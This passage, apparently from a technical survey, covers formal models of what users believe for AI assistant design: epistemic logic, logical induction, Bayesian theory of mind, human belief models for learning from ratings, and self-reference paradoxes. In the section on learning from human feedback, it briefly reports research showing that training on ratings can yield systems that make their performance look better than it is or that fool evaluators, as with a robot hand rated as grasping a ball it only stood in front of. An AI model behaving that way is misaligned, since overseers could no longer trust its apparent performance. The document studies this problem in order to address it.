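A specification may also need to limit how many layers of belief about belief it assumes a user can follow. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, set such a limit by giving every agent a *depth*. The depth of a sentence is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. "The results are in the scratch folder" has depth 0, "Ana knows that they are" has depth 1, and "the assistant knows that Ana knows that they are" has depth 2. An agent knows a sentence exactly when it is true at every world she considers possible and her depth is at least the sentence's depth.

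This limit doesn't help with r, which has depth 0. Arthaud and Rinard keep axiom K, so if Ana knows q and "if q then r", she knows r even if her own depth is 0. She knows every consequence that does not mention anyone's knowledge, however long the derivation.

The limit matters when users reason about the assistant. Suppose Ana knows that the assistant warns her about a hazard unless it knows that she already knows about the hazard. If it stays silent about a hazard, she could infer that it knows she already knows. The sentence "the assistant knows that Ana knows about the hazard" has depth 2, so she can know it only if her depth is at least 2. A designer who expects users to learn from the assistant's silence assumes that they can reason at that depth.

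Arthaud and Rinard illustrate the limit with the muddy children puzzle. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone wants to go and wash. If exactly two are muddy, each of them sees one muddy forehead and reasons that if her own were clean, the other muddy child would see no mud, conclude that she herself was muddy, and go to wash when first asked. When the other child does not go, each realises that she is muddy too. With more muddy children, the reasoning has more layers.

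In the version of the muddy children puzzle that Arthaud and Rinard analyse, the other muddy children announce in turn that they do not know whether they are muddy, and the last muddy child has to work out that she is. With k muddy children, she can succeed only if her depth is at least k − 1 and she knows that it is. She has to know this because she cannot use an announcement to rule anything out if she thinks she might be too shallow to follow it.

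They also prove that a stronger condition is enough, namely that the child knows that her depth is at least k − 1, and that a second muddy child knows that his own depth is at least k − 2, and so on down the line. Solving the puzzle therefore depends on the children's abilities and on what they know about one another's. Similarly, an assistant coordinating a group might correctly judge that each person can follow a plan, but the plan could still fail because they don't know this about one another.

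Announcements also use up depth in this logic. An agent of depth 3 who follows an announcement of depth 2 is left with a depth of 1. An agent too shallow to follow the announcement keeps her depth but cannot tell whether it took place. Arthaud and Rinard tried two simpler rules and found faults in both. Under one, an agent who receives an announcement beyond her depth no longer knows anything. Under the other, she can learn what a deeper agent has worked out from it.

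Their preferred rule avoids both faults, but under it a model can double in size with each announcement. Model checking is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, whereas in ordinary public announcement logic it takes polynomial time. The rule also never restores an agent's depth. A long series of such messages may tire people, but they recover, so a model of a user over a whole working day would need to let her depth increase again.

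### Reasoning that improves over time

The approaches so far set a fixed limit on reasoning. An alternative is to let a reasoner be uncertain about what follows from her beliefs and require her probabilities to improve as she thinks. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

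Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, present a standard called *logical induction*, which they had set out at greater length in 2016. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

- On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, which is its current probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.
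- A separate process, such as a program that searches for proofs, produces a growing list of sentences that the reasoner can trust.
- A *trader* is a strategy that buys and sells shares in response to the prices.
- A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. In working out these values, one considers only combinations of truth values that are consistent with the trusted sentences so far.

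The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this condition for any such list of trusted sentences, although it would need a lot of computing power.

The condition has several useful consequences. One is that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept rising and falling by a substantial amount, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making unlimited profits. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor can also recognise a pattern before it has proofs. If a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proof search confirms each theorem only much later.

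If a logical inductor had Ana's two messages on its list of trusted sentences, its price for r would approach 1, because r follows from them. But the condition does not fix the price on any particular day. Changing the prices on a finite number of days can change a trader's profits only by a bounded amount, so it cannot make the inductor exploitable. A logical inductor could therefore give r a probability of 0 for the first thousand days, but Ana's results will be gone after tonight.

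Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run and that the bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor. They also note that a logical inductor does not select what to reason about. This is a particular drawback in a model of Ana, who missed r because she never thought about her two messages together.

Logical induction is more relevant to the assistant's own reasoning. A designer could let the assistant be uncertain about what follows from its logs, rather than assume it knows every consequence, and use logical induction as a long-run standard for its probabilities. The designer would still have to test directly whether the assistant's estimate before tonight's restart is good enough.

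### Assumptions that the assistant can withdraw

An assistant often has to act before it knows how far its user has reasoned, so it can make a *default* assumption and keep it until it learns otherwise. The user model that Wolff and colleagues designed for the exercise-support agent works this way. The agent knows a sentence if it follows from what the user has entered and the rest of the agent's theory. It believes a sentence if it is true in every *minimal* model of that theory, roughly one that makes no more true than the theory requires.

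A default can reverse what such an agent believes. In their example, the user says that going to the gym with a friend is good for her health and her social life, but doesn't mention comfort. Without a default, the agent believes that the gym does not count against comfort. Wolff and colleagues then add the default assumption that an action counts against any value it is not known to promote. The agent now believes that the gym does count against comfort, although the user has told it nothing new. If she later says that the gym promotes comfort, the assumption no longer applies.

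Ana's assistant could use a default about reasoning:

> If Ana's belief base contains p and "if p then s", and she got both from the same message, the system should assume she believes s unless there is evidence that she missed it.

Ana's premises came from different messages, so the assistant would not assume that she believes r, and it would warn her. If both premises had been in the maintenance notice, the assistant would have assumed that she believed r and stayed silent. If she then put "copy results from scratch folder" in her calendar for tomorrow, that would be evidence that she had missed r, so the assistant could withdraw the assumption and warn her.

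The default applies only to sentences in Ana's belief base. If it also applied to the beliefs it had added, a message containing a hundred linked conditionals would lead the assistant to credit her with all hundred conclusions, and the collapse would return as an assumption. A designer who wants to credit her with two or three steps of inference should state that limit and count the steps from the base.

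Withdrawing a default is easier than dealing with contradictory information. Wolff and colleagues left belief revision to future work, though the agent would need it if the user changed her mind or had entered something wrong. Their axioms also make the agent's knowledge and beliefs closed under implication, so the agent itself is still an ideal reasoner.

The right default depends on how the assistant will use it. A missed warning would harm Ana far more than an unnecessary one, so the warning rule should credit her with r only if there is good evidence that she has inferred it. Explaining every step would waste a good student's time, so a tutoring program can assume she will manage the kinds of step she has managed before, and explain a step when she gets it wrong.

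## What must a numerical model of a user's beliefs contain?

A default makes the assistant treat Ana as either having inferred r or not. To weigh the harm of a missed warning against the nuisance of an unnecessary one, the assistant would do better to estimate how likely she is to have inferred r. Her actions are evidence of whether she has, but they also depend on what she wants.

Cognitive scientists model this kind of inference with *Bayesian theory of mind*. An observer starts from an account of how beliefs and goals lead people to act, and works backwards from someone's actions to the beliefs and goals that best explain them. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use a version with three main parts:

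- *Prior* probabilities for the goals a person might have, the states the world might be in, and the beliefs she might start with.
- A rule for how her beliefs change. When she sees something, she drops every state that conflicts with it.
- A rule for how she acts. The lower she expects the cost of reaching her goal by an action to be, the more likely she is to choose it, but she sometimes chooses a worse one.

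After each action, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

> The new probability of a combination of goal and beliefs is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that someone with that goal and those beliefs would act this way.

The observer has to infer goals and beliefs together because an action rarely settles either alone. Someone who goes out without an umbrella may believe it will stay dry or may not mind getting wet.

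*The Theory of Mind Utility* objects that this approach generally takes beliefs as inputs instead of deriving them from what a person has encountered. The objection does not quite apply to Ying and colleagues' version, in which the observer infers a person's initial beliefs from their actions. But people in that version learn only by looking, and Ana learned both of her premises from messages, so a designer would have to add a rule for how much she believes what others tell her. *The Theory of Mind Utility* suggests using its own method to work out the beliefs and then a Bayesian model to infer the goals.

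### Coherent probabilities bring omniscience back

In Ying and colleagues' model, a person's beliefs are a set of possible states of the world, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the states where it is true. Every state that makes q and "if q then r" true also makes r true, so Ana's probabilities must satisfy:

> P(r) ≥ P(q and (if q then r))

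If the user is certain of both premises, she is certain of r. If she gives each premise a probability of 0.95, the probability that both are true is at least 0.90, so r also gets at least 0.90. Replacing yes-or-no beliefs with numbers does not remove logical omniscience, because the states are still possible worlds.

This can also lead the assistant to misjudge what Ana wants. Suppose she has to start tonight's restart herself. At six o'clock she gives the command, and the machine waits ten minutes before carrying it out, so there is still time to warn her. The assistant uses these invented figures:

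- The prior probability that Ana does not care about the results is 0.1.
- If she does not care, or has missed r, the chance that she gives the command is 0.9.
- If she cares and believes r, the chance is 0.05.

A model that cannot represent her as having missed r allows only two explanations for the command. Either she does not care, which has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or she cares and gave the command anyway, perhaps by a slip, which has a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The probability that she does not care is therefore 0.09 / 0.135, or about 0.67.

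Now suppose the model allows a 0.4 chance that she has missed r:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the command | Prior × chance | Probability after the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not care | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| She cares and has missed r | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.324 | 0.73 |
| She cares and believes r | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.06 |

Ana now most likely needs a warning. The first model excluded that possibility before she did anything, so it attributed her mistake to indifference. An assistant using that model would stay silent tonight and might also leave her results out of the next backup.

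More evidence can make the error worse. Suppose the machine offers to copy recent files before it restarts, and Ana declines. If her refusal has the same probabilities as the command did, the omniscient model now assigns a probability of 0.97 to her not caring about her results, while the other model assigns 0.22.

The figure of 0.4 is the hardest to justify. Inference budgets estimated from a user's earlier behaviour might help, but they may not apply to other tasks. The assistant does not need an exact figure, though. Even a 0.1 chance that Ana has missed r lowers the probability that she does not care from 0.67 to 0.43, and puts the probability that she cares and has missed r at 0.38. That is more than enough to justify a warning she can read in a few seconds.

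A numerical model of Ana therefore needs a variable for whether she has inferred r, in addition to the weights on possible worlds. When the variable is "missed", the designer can predict her actions from only the beliefs she is using at the time, as in the account that divides beliefs into fragments. Her probabilities are then coherent within each fragment but not across all of them.

### From probabilities to sentences about belief

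The assistant's warning rule refers to what Ana believes, so a designer who uses probabilities has to say which probabilities count as believing r. Ying and colleagues do this with an *epistemic language of thought*, a formal language in which sentences about belief are true or false depending on how a person's probabilities compare with certain thresholds. They took starting thresholds from earlier research on words such as "likely", then adjusted them to fit people's judgements. The table gives some of the results.

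| Sentence | Truth condition |
|---|---|
| Ana believes p | P(p) ≥ 0.75 |
| Ana is certain that p | P(p) ≥ 0.95 |
| Ana believes that p might be true | P(p) ≥ 0.20 |
| Ana believes that p is more likely than s | P(p) > P(s) |
| Ana knows that p | P(p) ≥ 0.75, and p is true |
| Ana does not know that p | P(p) < 0.75, and p is true |

These conditions remove some of the closure properties, including closure under conjunction. Losing that one is an improvement, because Ana can believe every entry in her table without believing that the whole table is correct.

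Closure under implication also fails. If Ana gives q and "if q then r" a probability of 0.8 each, r can have a probability as low as 0.6, so she can believe the premises without believing the conclusion. But these probabilities describe someone who doubts what she has read. The language cannot express Ana's actual state, in which she accepts both messages without hesitation but has not put them together.

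It cannot describe her either if she also believes not-r, as her calendar entry for tomorrow implied. At most two of these three beliefs can be true at once, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. For all three to meet the threshold of 0.75, their probabilities would have to add up to at least 2.25.

In this language, the sentence after "believes" has to be about the world, not about anyone's beliefs. The assistant's uncertainty about Ana is represented separately, by the probability it gives to the whole sentence "Ana believes r". In the restart example, that probability starts at 0.6 and falls to about 0.18 after she gives the command, assuming that whether people believe r doesn't depend on whether they care about their results.

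### How well the thresholds match human judgement

Ying and colleagues tested their model with animations of a character trying to reach one of four gems in a maze. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes. One group of participants wrote sentences describing the character's beliefs about the boxes, either at the start or at the current moment. Two other groups, 198 people in all, rated how likely a selection of these sentences was to be true. The 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 translated each sentence into the formal language. It translated 91 per cent of them correctly, compared with 42 per cent when it translated them directly into comparisons of probabilities.

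The model's score for a sentence depends on whether the character's actions fit the sentence better than its negation, and by how much, so the score is 0.5 if there is no evidence either way. The table shows how closely several methods' scores correlated with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 |
| Model whose character cannot plan to fetch a key first | 0.40 |
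| Model whose character already knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o with the best prompt tried | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the best prompt tried | 0.23 |

The two language models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between versions of the Bayesian model is more useful. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) had already scored sentences about belief against goals, beliefs and plans that an observer infers jointly. According to the later paper, that model assumed all the character's beliefs were true. A model with this assumption is almost useless for judging sentences about someone who is searching for something.

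The results are weaker evidence for the particular thresholds. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same ratings they used for the test, although the correlation was still 0.71 with the worst-fitting thresholds. To keep the calculation manageable, they also built each of the character's initial beliefs from three equal weights. A sentence could therefore never have a probability strictly between 2/3 and 1, so thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 gave the same results. A specification should not treat 0.75 as a measured fact about what "believes" means.

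The human ratings also differed from the model's on claims about knowledge. In one animation, the character walks confidently past two boxes towards a third. The model treats knowledge as true belief, so it gives a probability below 0.5 to the claim that the character does not know which box contains the red key. People rated that claim above 0.5, apparently because the character had not yet looked inside. For sentences about what the character knew at the start, the correlation between the model and human ratings was only 0.31, even with hand-made translations. If a designer tells users that the assistant tracks what they "know", users may therefore understand the word differently from the designer.

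The raters themselves missed logical consequences. The character opened box 1 first while looking for a red key, which implies that it did not initially think a red key was most likely in box 2. Once the evidence was in, the model gave a score of zero to the statement that the character initially thought a red key was most likely in box 2, but the raters did not reject it. The model assumes logical omniscience both in the character's probabilities and in the observer's reasoning about them.

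This experiment tests agreement between a model and onlookers. The character is an animation with no beliefs of its own, so the test cannot show whether the method recovers what a real user believes. The method would also be hard to extend to Ana's working day, because the program checked every combination of goal, initial state and initial belief (up to 5,940) and took up to 20 seconds per action for the largest mazes.

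A designer also has to choose which beliefs to track, since Ana has too many to list. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, asked 41 people to watch similar animations and rank three statements about the character's beliefs by how natural they would be to say. The best single predictor of the rankings was whether the belief made a difference to what the character did, with a correlation of 0.81. The probability that the statement was true had a correlation of only 0.36, but the researchers deliberately chose only plausible statements, which limited how much accuracy could affect the rankings. The result suggests a reasonable rule for the assistant, which is to track a belief when Ana would act differently without it. Her belief about r meets this condition, because in the example it changes the chance of the command from 0.9 to 0.05.

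### Learning what a user values from what she thinks she saw

In the restart example, Ana's goals were inferred from an action. Developers more often learn what people want by having them rate an AI system's behaviour, a method known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. But a person can rate only what she believes the system did. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people watching the video rated it well because they thought it had succeeded.

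Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled an evaluator's belief as a probability distribution over *trajectories*, complete records of what happened. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on ratings based on this belief is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, puts extra effort into impressing the evaluator, or both. A developer who knows and accounts for what the evaluator could see can sometimes infer what she values from her ratings, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback would be enough to determine her values.

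Nobody actually has a probability for every trajectory. A system that chooses among five actions at each of 20 steps already has about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, high-level properties such as whether a story is scary or a piece of code is valid. Their *human belief model* has four parts:

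- The *feature set* lists the properties that matter to the person.
- The *ontology* gives the actual strength of each feature in each trajectory. (The word more often refers to the list of features itself.)
- The *feature belief function* gives the strength that the person believes each feature has when she sees a particular *observation*, such as a video or a status message.
- The *valid reward objects* are the ways of valuing the features that the designer has not ruled out in advance. A *reward object* gives each feature a number, which is negative if the person dislikes it.

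The true value of a trajectory is the sum of its features' actual strengths, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. Her rating of an observation uses the same weights, but with the strengths she believes the features have. The designer knows the ratings and wants to know the true values.

Suppose Ana cares about two features of the assistant's overnight work, whether it backed up her results and whether it freed disk space. On one night it only frees space, but the message "Maintenance complete" leads her to believe it did both. On another night it only backs up her results, and she correctly believes this.

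| What the assistant did | Actual features | What Ana saw | Features she believed in | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freed disk space | (0, 1) | "Maintenance complete" | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Backed up her results | (1, 0) | "Backup complete" | (1, 0) | 3 |

If the assistant matches each rating with what it actually did, it concludes that Ana prefers free disk space to a backup, by 4 to 3. With the belief model, it instead matches each rating with what she believed it did. The second rating then implies that a backup is worth 3 to her, and the first implies that a backup and free space together are worth 4. Free space is therefore worth 1, so the assistant should back up her results.

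### When ratings leave her values open

From the "Maintenance complete" rating alone, the assistant could infer that the two features are worth 4 together, but not how much each is worth. The reward objects (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0) all fit this rating. The uncertainty would not shrink even if Ana saw the same message and gave the same rating a hundred times.

Lang and Forré describe exactly what remains open. Let E be the operation that maps a reward object to ratings of all the observations, and Λ the operation that maps it to values of all the trajectories. Both are linear, so they preserve sums and differences.

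1. Suppose two valid reward objects both produce the ratings Ana gave. Their difference, v, then produces a rating of zero for every observation, so E(v) = 0. The set of all such v is the *kernel* of E.
2. The valid reward objects form a vector space, so the difference between any two of them is also valid.
3. The two reward objects assign values to the trajectories that differ by Λ(v).
4. Conversely, adding any valid v in the kernel to Ana's true reward object produces another one that fits her ratings equally well.

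The *ambiguity*, meaning the set of possible errors in the values of the trajectories, is therefore:

> Λ(ker(E) ∩ V), where V is the set of valid reward objects.

With the "Maintenance complete" message alone, the kernel contains every pair (t, −t), because raising one value by t and lowering the other by t leaves the rating unchanged. Each trajectory shows exactly one feature, so Λ maps (t, −t) to an error of t for backing up and −t for freeing space, which can reverse Ana's preference. Adding the "Backup complete" message requires t to be zero, which removes the ambiguity.

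The formula applies Λ because some gaps in the assistant's knowledge don't matter. Suppose Ana would also like a faster processor, but the assistant can't install one and she never believes it has. The assistant can't learn from her ratings how much she wants one. The kernel therefore contains nonzero elements, but every trajectory still gets the right value.

A belief model is *complete* if its ambiguity is zero. A model is complete whenever the actual features of every trajectory can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of what the person believed on different occasions. If the designer has ruled out no reward objects in advance, every complete model must meet this condition. In Ana's case, (0, 1) is (1, 1) minus (1, 0), so its value is 4 − 3 = 1.

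Prior knowledge can replace an observation. If the designer knew that a backup is worth three times as much to Ana as free space, the first rating would be enough, since 3 and 1 are the only values in that ratio that add up to 4. But the knowledge has to take the form of a linear equation. A designer who knows only that Ana prefers backups to free space cannot express that in the model, because reward objects that satisfy an inequality do not form a vector space.

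A designer can recover a person's values from her ratings even if she doesn't notice every problem. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. If she notices a vulnerability in another block, the designer can still recover her values, provided the designer knows she missed the first one. If she never notices a vulnerability, her ratings are compatible with values that reward vulnerabilities.

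Suppose instead that the designer assumes she sees everything. Say she values valid code at 2 and a vulnerability at −10, but rates the block 2 because she hasn't noticed its vulnerability. A designer who has learned from her other ratings that she values validity at 2 will conclude that she values vulnerabilities at 0. The same error occurred in the restart example, where crediting Ana with a conclusion she had missed made her look indifferent to her results.

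Features can also describe incoherent beliefs. Neither of the assistant's two trajectories includes both a backup and free disk space, so no probability distribution over them has (1, 1) as its average. If these were the only possible trajectories, the 2024 model could not represent what Ana believed after reading "Maintenance complete". Similarly, a designer could use q, "if q then r" and r as features and describe Ana with the vector (1, 1, 0), which violates the inequality that made a user with coherent probabilities omniscient. The disadvantage is that the feature belief function, like a list of sentences, has no laws of its own, so the designer has to find out separately what Ana believes about each feature.

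### Using a model that is richer than the user's own

Designers rarely know which features a person has in mind, but Lang and Forré show that designers can sometimes manage without knowing. One belief model *covers* a second if every valid reward object in the second has a valid counterpart in the first that gives the same values for all trajectories and the same ratings for all observations. If a model is complete and covers the person's true model, any valid reward object in it that fits the person's ratings gives every trajectory its correct value.

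For example, the assistant might distinguish backups to disk A from backups to disk B, while Ana thinks only of her results being backed up. The assistant's model has three features, and adding its two backup features together gives her single backup feature. Her reward object (3, 1) becomes (3, 3, 1) in the assistant's model. The assistant's model covers hers as long as it also describes her beliefs correctly using its three features.

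A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model and may have more. Suppose both messages lead Ana to believe that the backup went to disk A. Her ratings then don't determine the value of a backup to disk B in the assistant's model, although she sees no difference between the disks. The designer can remove this ambiguity by allowing only reward objects that value the two disks equally. Lang and Forré work through a similar case, in which a hand presses a button on a small grid and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. A model that distinguishes every position has no ambiguity if rotated and mirrored positions must have the same value, but has some if their values may differ.

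A model can meet the definition without being useful. For example, a model with the single feature "goodness" can represent anyone's values and ratings. But its ontology specifies how good each trajectory is, so a designer could write down that ontology only if they already knew what they wanted to learn from the model.

### What the theory takes for granted

Lang and Forré prove theorems and illustrate them with small invented cases, but they report no experiments. They assume that the designer knows the person's belief model exactly, or has another model that covers it exactly. They leave open how wrong the inferred values could be if the model of her beliefs is only roughly right, although they point to such a result for the 2024 version.

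The theory also assumes that a person's values add up across features. If Ana values a backup only when someone has checked it, the designer has to include "checked backup" as a separate feature. Finally, the theory assumes that she can rate each observation with an exact number, but people usually just say which of two outputs they prefer. These choices reveal ratings only up to a constant, which can distort the inferred values unless the feature strengths have the same total in every trajectory and every observation.

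To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on broad data. The network's internal activations would serve as the features. The procedure has three steps:

1. An adapted copy of the network, which is supposed to understand an observation as the person does, reads what she saw.
2. The developer trains a set of weights that turns the copy's activations into a prediction of her rating.
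3. The developer applies the same weights to the original network's activations as it reads the complete trajectory. The result is the estimated true value.

This requires a linear translation from the activations to the person's own features. Research that finds human-interpretable features in such activations gives some support for this, but an exact translation would require a very capable network. For example, if the person cares whether a proof is correct, the network has to be able to distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones. The observations also have to be varied enough that the person notices each possible kind of problem in at least some of them.

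The most speculative requirement is that the adapted copy must miss what the person misses. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to achieve this. If the person lacks information that nobody could work out from the observation, the original network can read the same observation. Otherwise, the developer could prompt or fine-tune the network to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version from its training. They acknowledge that a network may imitate people's answers without having similar internal states. Researchers have sometimes read the truth of a statement from a network's activations even when its output was false.

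None of these suggestions clearly fits Ana. She has all the information, so an unmodified network that read her two messages together would probably infer r. A prompt to think like a typical evaluator describes people in general, most of whom would also infer r if they saw the messages side by side. An earlier version of the network would fail at difficult problems, whereas Ana missed an easy inference because she read its premises weeks apart. An adapted copy could reproduce her mistake only if it also received the messages separately and did not combine them. Lang and Forré suggest first testing their proposal on simulated people whose features and beliefs the researchers have set. Such a test could include a simulated Ana, whose ratings depend on which messages she has considered together.

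## Which beliefs about beliefs cannot be represented consistently?

Some representations of a user's beliefs are impossible, however well she reasons and however much the designer knows about her. Three theorems each identify requirements that look reasonable individually but cannot all be satisfied together. The theorems concern languages in which a sentence can refer to itself, pairs of agents who each have a complete model of the other, and users who lack a concept.

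### Belief as a property of sentences

In a Kripke model, "Ana believes" is an operator that attaches to a particular sentence, such as q, but not to a variable, so the language cannot express "Ana believes everything in the notice". Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* describes an alternative that has attracted AI researchers. It treats belief as a *predicate*, a property that a sentence has or lacks, which lets a designer write general claims such as "the assistant knows everything that Ana knows".

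A belief predicate needs names for sentences, and the usual method is to give every sentence and formula a code number. "Ana believes p" then becomes a statement about p's number, and arithmetic is enough to construct a sentence about itself. Let F(x) be the formula "Ana does not believe the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x", and let n be F's code number. Then F(n) is about the result of putting n into F, which is F(n) itself. Call this sentence δ. Arithmetic proves that δ is true exactly when Ana does not believe δ.

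In 1980 the philosopher Richmond Thomason showed that such a sentence is incompatible with some modest principles of belief. In Bolander's version there are five:

| Principle | What it requires of Ana |
|---|---|
| Trust | For every sentence p, she believes "if Ana believes p, then p" |
| Closure | If she believes p and "if p then s", she believes s |
| Arithmetic | She believes every theorem of arithmetic |
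| Self-knowledge | If she believes p, she believes that she believes p |
| Consistency | She never believes a sentence of the form "p and not-p" |

The contradiction takes five steps:

1. By trust, Ana believes "if Ana believes δ, then δ".
2. Arithmetic proves δ from that conditional. If δ were false, Ana would believe it, and the conditional would then make it true. By arithmetic and closure, she therefore believes δ.
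3. By self-knowledge, she believes that she believes δ.
4. Arithmetic also proves "if δ, then Ana does not believe δ". By closure, she believes that she does not believe δ.
5. Her beliefs now contradict each other. By closure she believes every sentence, which violates consistency.

According to *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001), Thomason's result shows that, given such principles, an ideal believer with consistent beliefs cannot believe even Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication. Richard Montague had proved a similar result for knowledge in 1963, replacing the principles of self-knowledge and consistency with the requirement that whatever Ana knows is true. If she knew δ, δ would be true, so she would not know it. She therefore does not know δ. But the first two steps above also work for knowledge, so she does know it.

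Trust is the most doubtful principle as a description of people, since a modest user expects some of her beliefs to be false. But a designer who uses the standard logic KD45 has already accepted its counterpart, which holds in every Kripke model that satisfies axiom 5. KD45 stays consistent because its language cannot express δ. Perlis (1988) argued in *Languages with self-reference II* that this is the only advantage of treating belief as an operator, and that modal logics are no safer from inconsistency once they have the same means of self-reference.

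The contradiction also doesn't depend on Ana being able to follow long proofs. Deriving it uses trust and self-knowledge once each and closure a few times, so the same contradiction would arise for a user who could make only a few short inferences about δ. A plain belief base avoids the problem because it imposes no closure. It can contain δ without implying anything further about what Ana explicitly believes.

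### Limiting which sentences the principles cover

In the late 1980s, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque found a way to keep both the principles and δ by applying the principles only to *regular* sentences. In a regular sentence, the belief predicate applies only to a sentence written out in full, never to a variable that stands for a whole sentence. "Ana believes that the assistant believes q" is regular. So is "there is a folder x such that Ana believes the results are in x", because the variable stands for a folder.

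They proved that the principles are consistent with arithmetic under this restriction, by translating them into a modal logic. Bolander gives a different proof that makes the reason easier to see. A regular sentence about belief mentions another regular sentence, which may mention a third, but each has fewer layers of belief than the one before. The series must end at a sentence that does not mention belief, so one can settle the truth values by starting there and working back. The series for δ never ends, because δ mentions only itself.

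The restriction excludes a user's belief that the system says only what it believes, which is Bolander's example of a sentence that is not regular. An assistant may well need to represent this belief. Ana holds it if she thinks her assistant is honest. If the assistant then tells her that the restart is at nine, the principles no longer imply that she believes the assistant believes this, because closure does not cover her general belief.

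Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered much of this in 1998 by allowing general claims about a protected class of sentences. In Bolander's version of their proof, the protected sentences are the regular ones. Ana can then believe that the assistant believes every regular sentence it utters. This covers what the assistant tells her about folders, restarts and particular beliefs, but not its general claims about what she believes.

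Bolander extended the class again to allow unprotected general claims that do not deny belief. He also showed that it cannot be extended much further. Suppose a notebook contains only the sentence "This notebook contains a sentence that Ana does not believe". If we require Ana to believe that sentence exactly when it is true, we get a contradiction. This requirement is stronger than Thomason's principles, but the self-reference comes from an ordinary fact about a notebook and needs no coding in arithmetic. A designer who lets the assistant store unrestricted sentences about "everything in the log" could create such a case by accident.

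### Two agents who each model the other

The next limit appears even when no sentence refers to itself directly. It concerns a user who forms a view of the assistant while the assistant forms a view of her. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, study two players, Ann and Bob. Each player has a set of possible states, and each state of one player considers certain states of the other possible. They distinguish two attitudes:

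- Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true at every state of his that she considers possible.
- Ann *assumes* a statement about Bob if the states of his that she considers possible are exactly those where it is true.

An assumption is therefore a player's whole view of the other. If Ann assumes that Bob is in the office, she also believes it, and every other belief she has about him follows from it. Brandenburger and Keisler show that the following combination is impossible:

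> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. This leads to a contradiction whether or not she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does, then the assumption she attributes to Bob is right, so she does not believe that it is wrong. If she does not, then the assumption she attributes to him is wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong.

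The formal proof replaces "Bob's assumption is wrong" with "Bob does not consider Ann's actual state possible". Let D be the condition that, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible, Bob does not consider her own state possible. Suppose Ann is in state x and believes that Bob assumes D.

1. If D is true of x, take any state of Bob's that Ann considers possible. By D, it does not consider x possible. But in that state Bob assumes D, so he considers every state where D is true possible, including x.
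2. If D is false of x, Ann considers possible some state of Bob's that does consider x possible. But in that state Bob assumes D, so he considers only states where D is true. D is then true of x after all.

The first case depends on the word "assumes". If Bob merely believed D, he could consider only some D-states possible and leave x out, avoiding the contradiction.

### What the theorem rules out

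A belief model is *complete* for a language if, whenever a statement in that language is true at some state of one player, the other player has a state that assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, the language with "and", "not", "every" and "some" that can describe who considers which states possible. Every model has a *hole*, a statement about one player that is possible but that the other never assumes. They also show where to look. At least one hole occurs at one of these statements:

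- a statement that is true in every state
- Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

If there were no holes at the first four, "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" would be true at some state. There would then need to be a state in which Bob assumes this statement, and a state in which Ann assumes that Bob assumes it. The proof above shows that this is impossible.

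Counting shows the difficulty in small models. If Ana has three possible states, they form seven non-empty sets, so an assistant that can assume any of these sets needs at least seven states. Those seven states form 127 non-empty sets, far too many for Ana's three states to assume. The theorem is stronger than this counting argument because it also applies when only the sets describable in a first-order language must be assumed, and in an infinite model these may be only a small fraction of all the sets.

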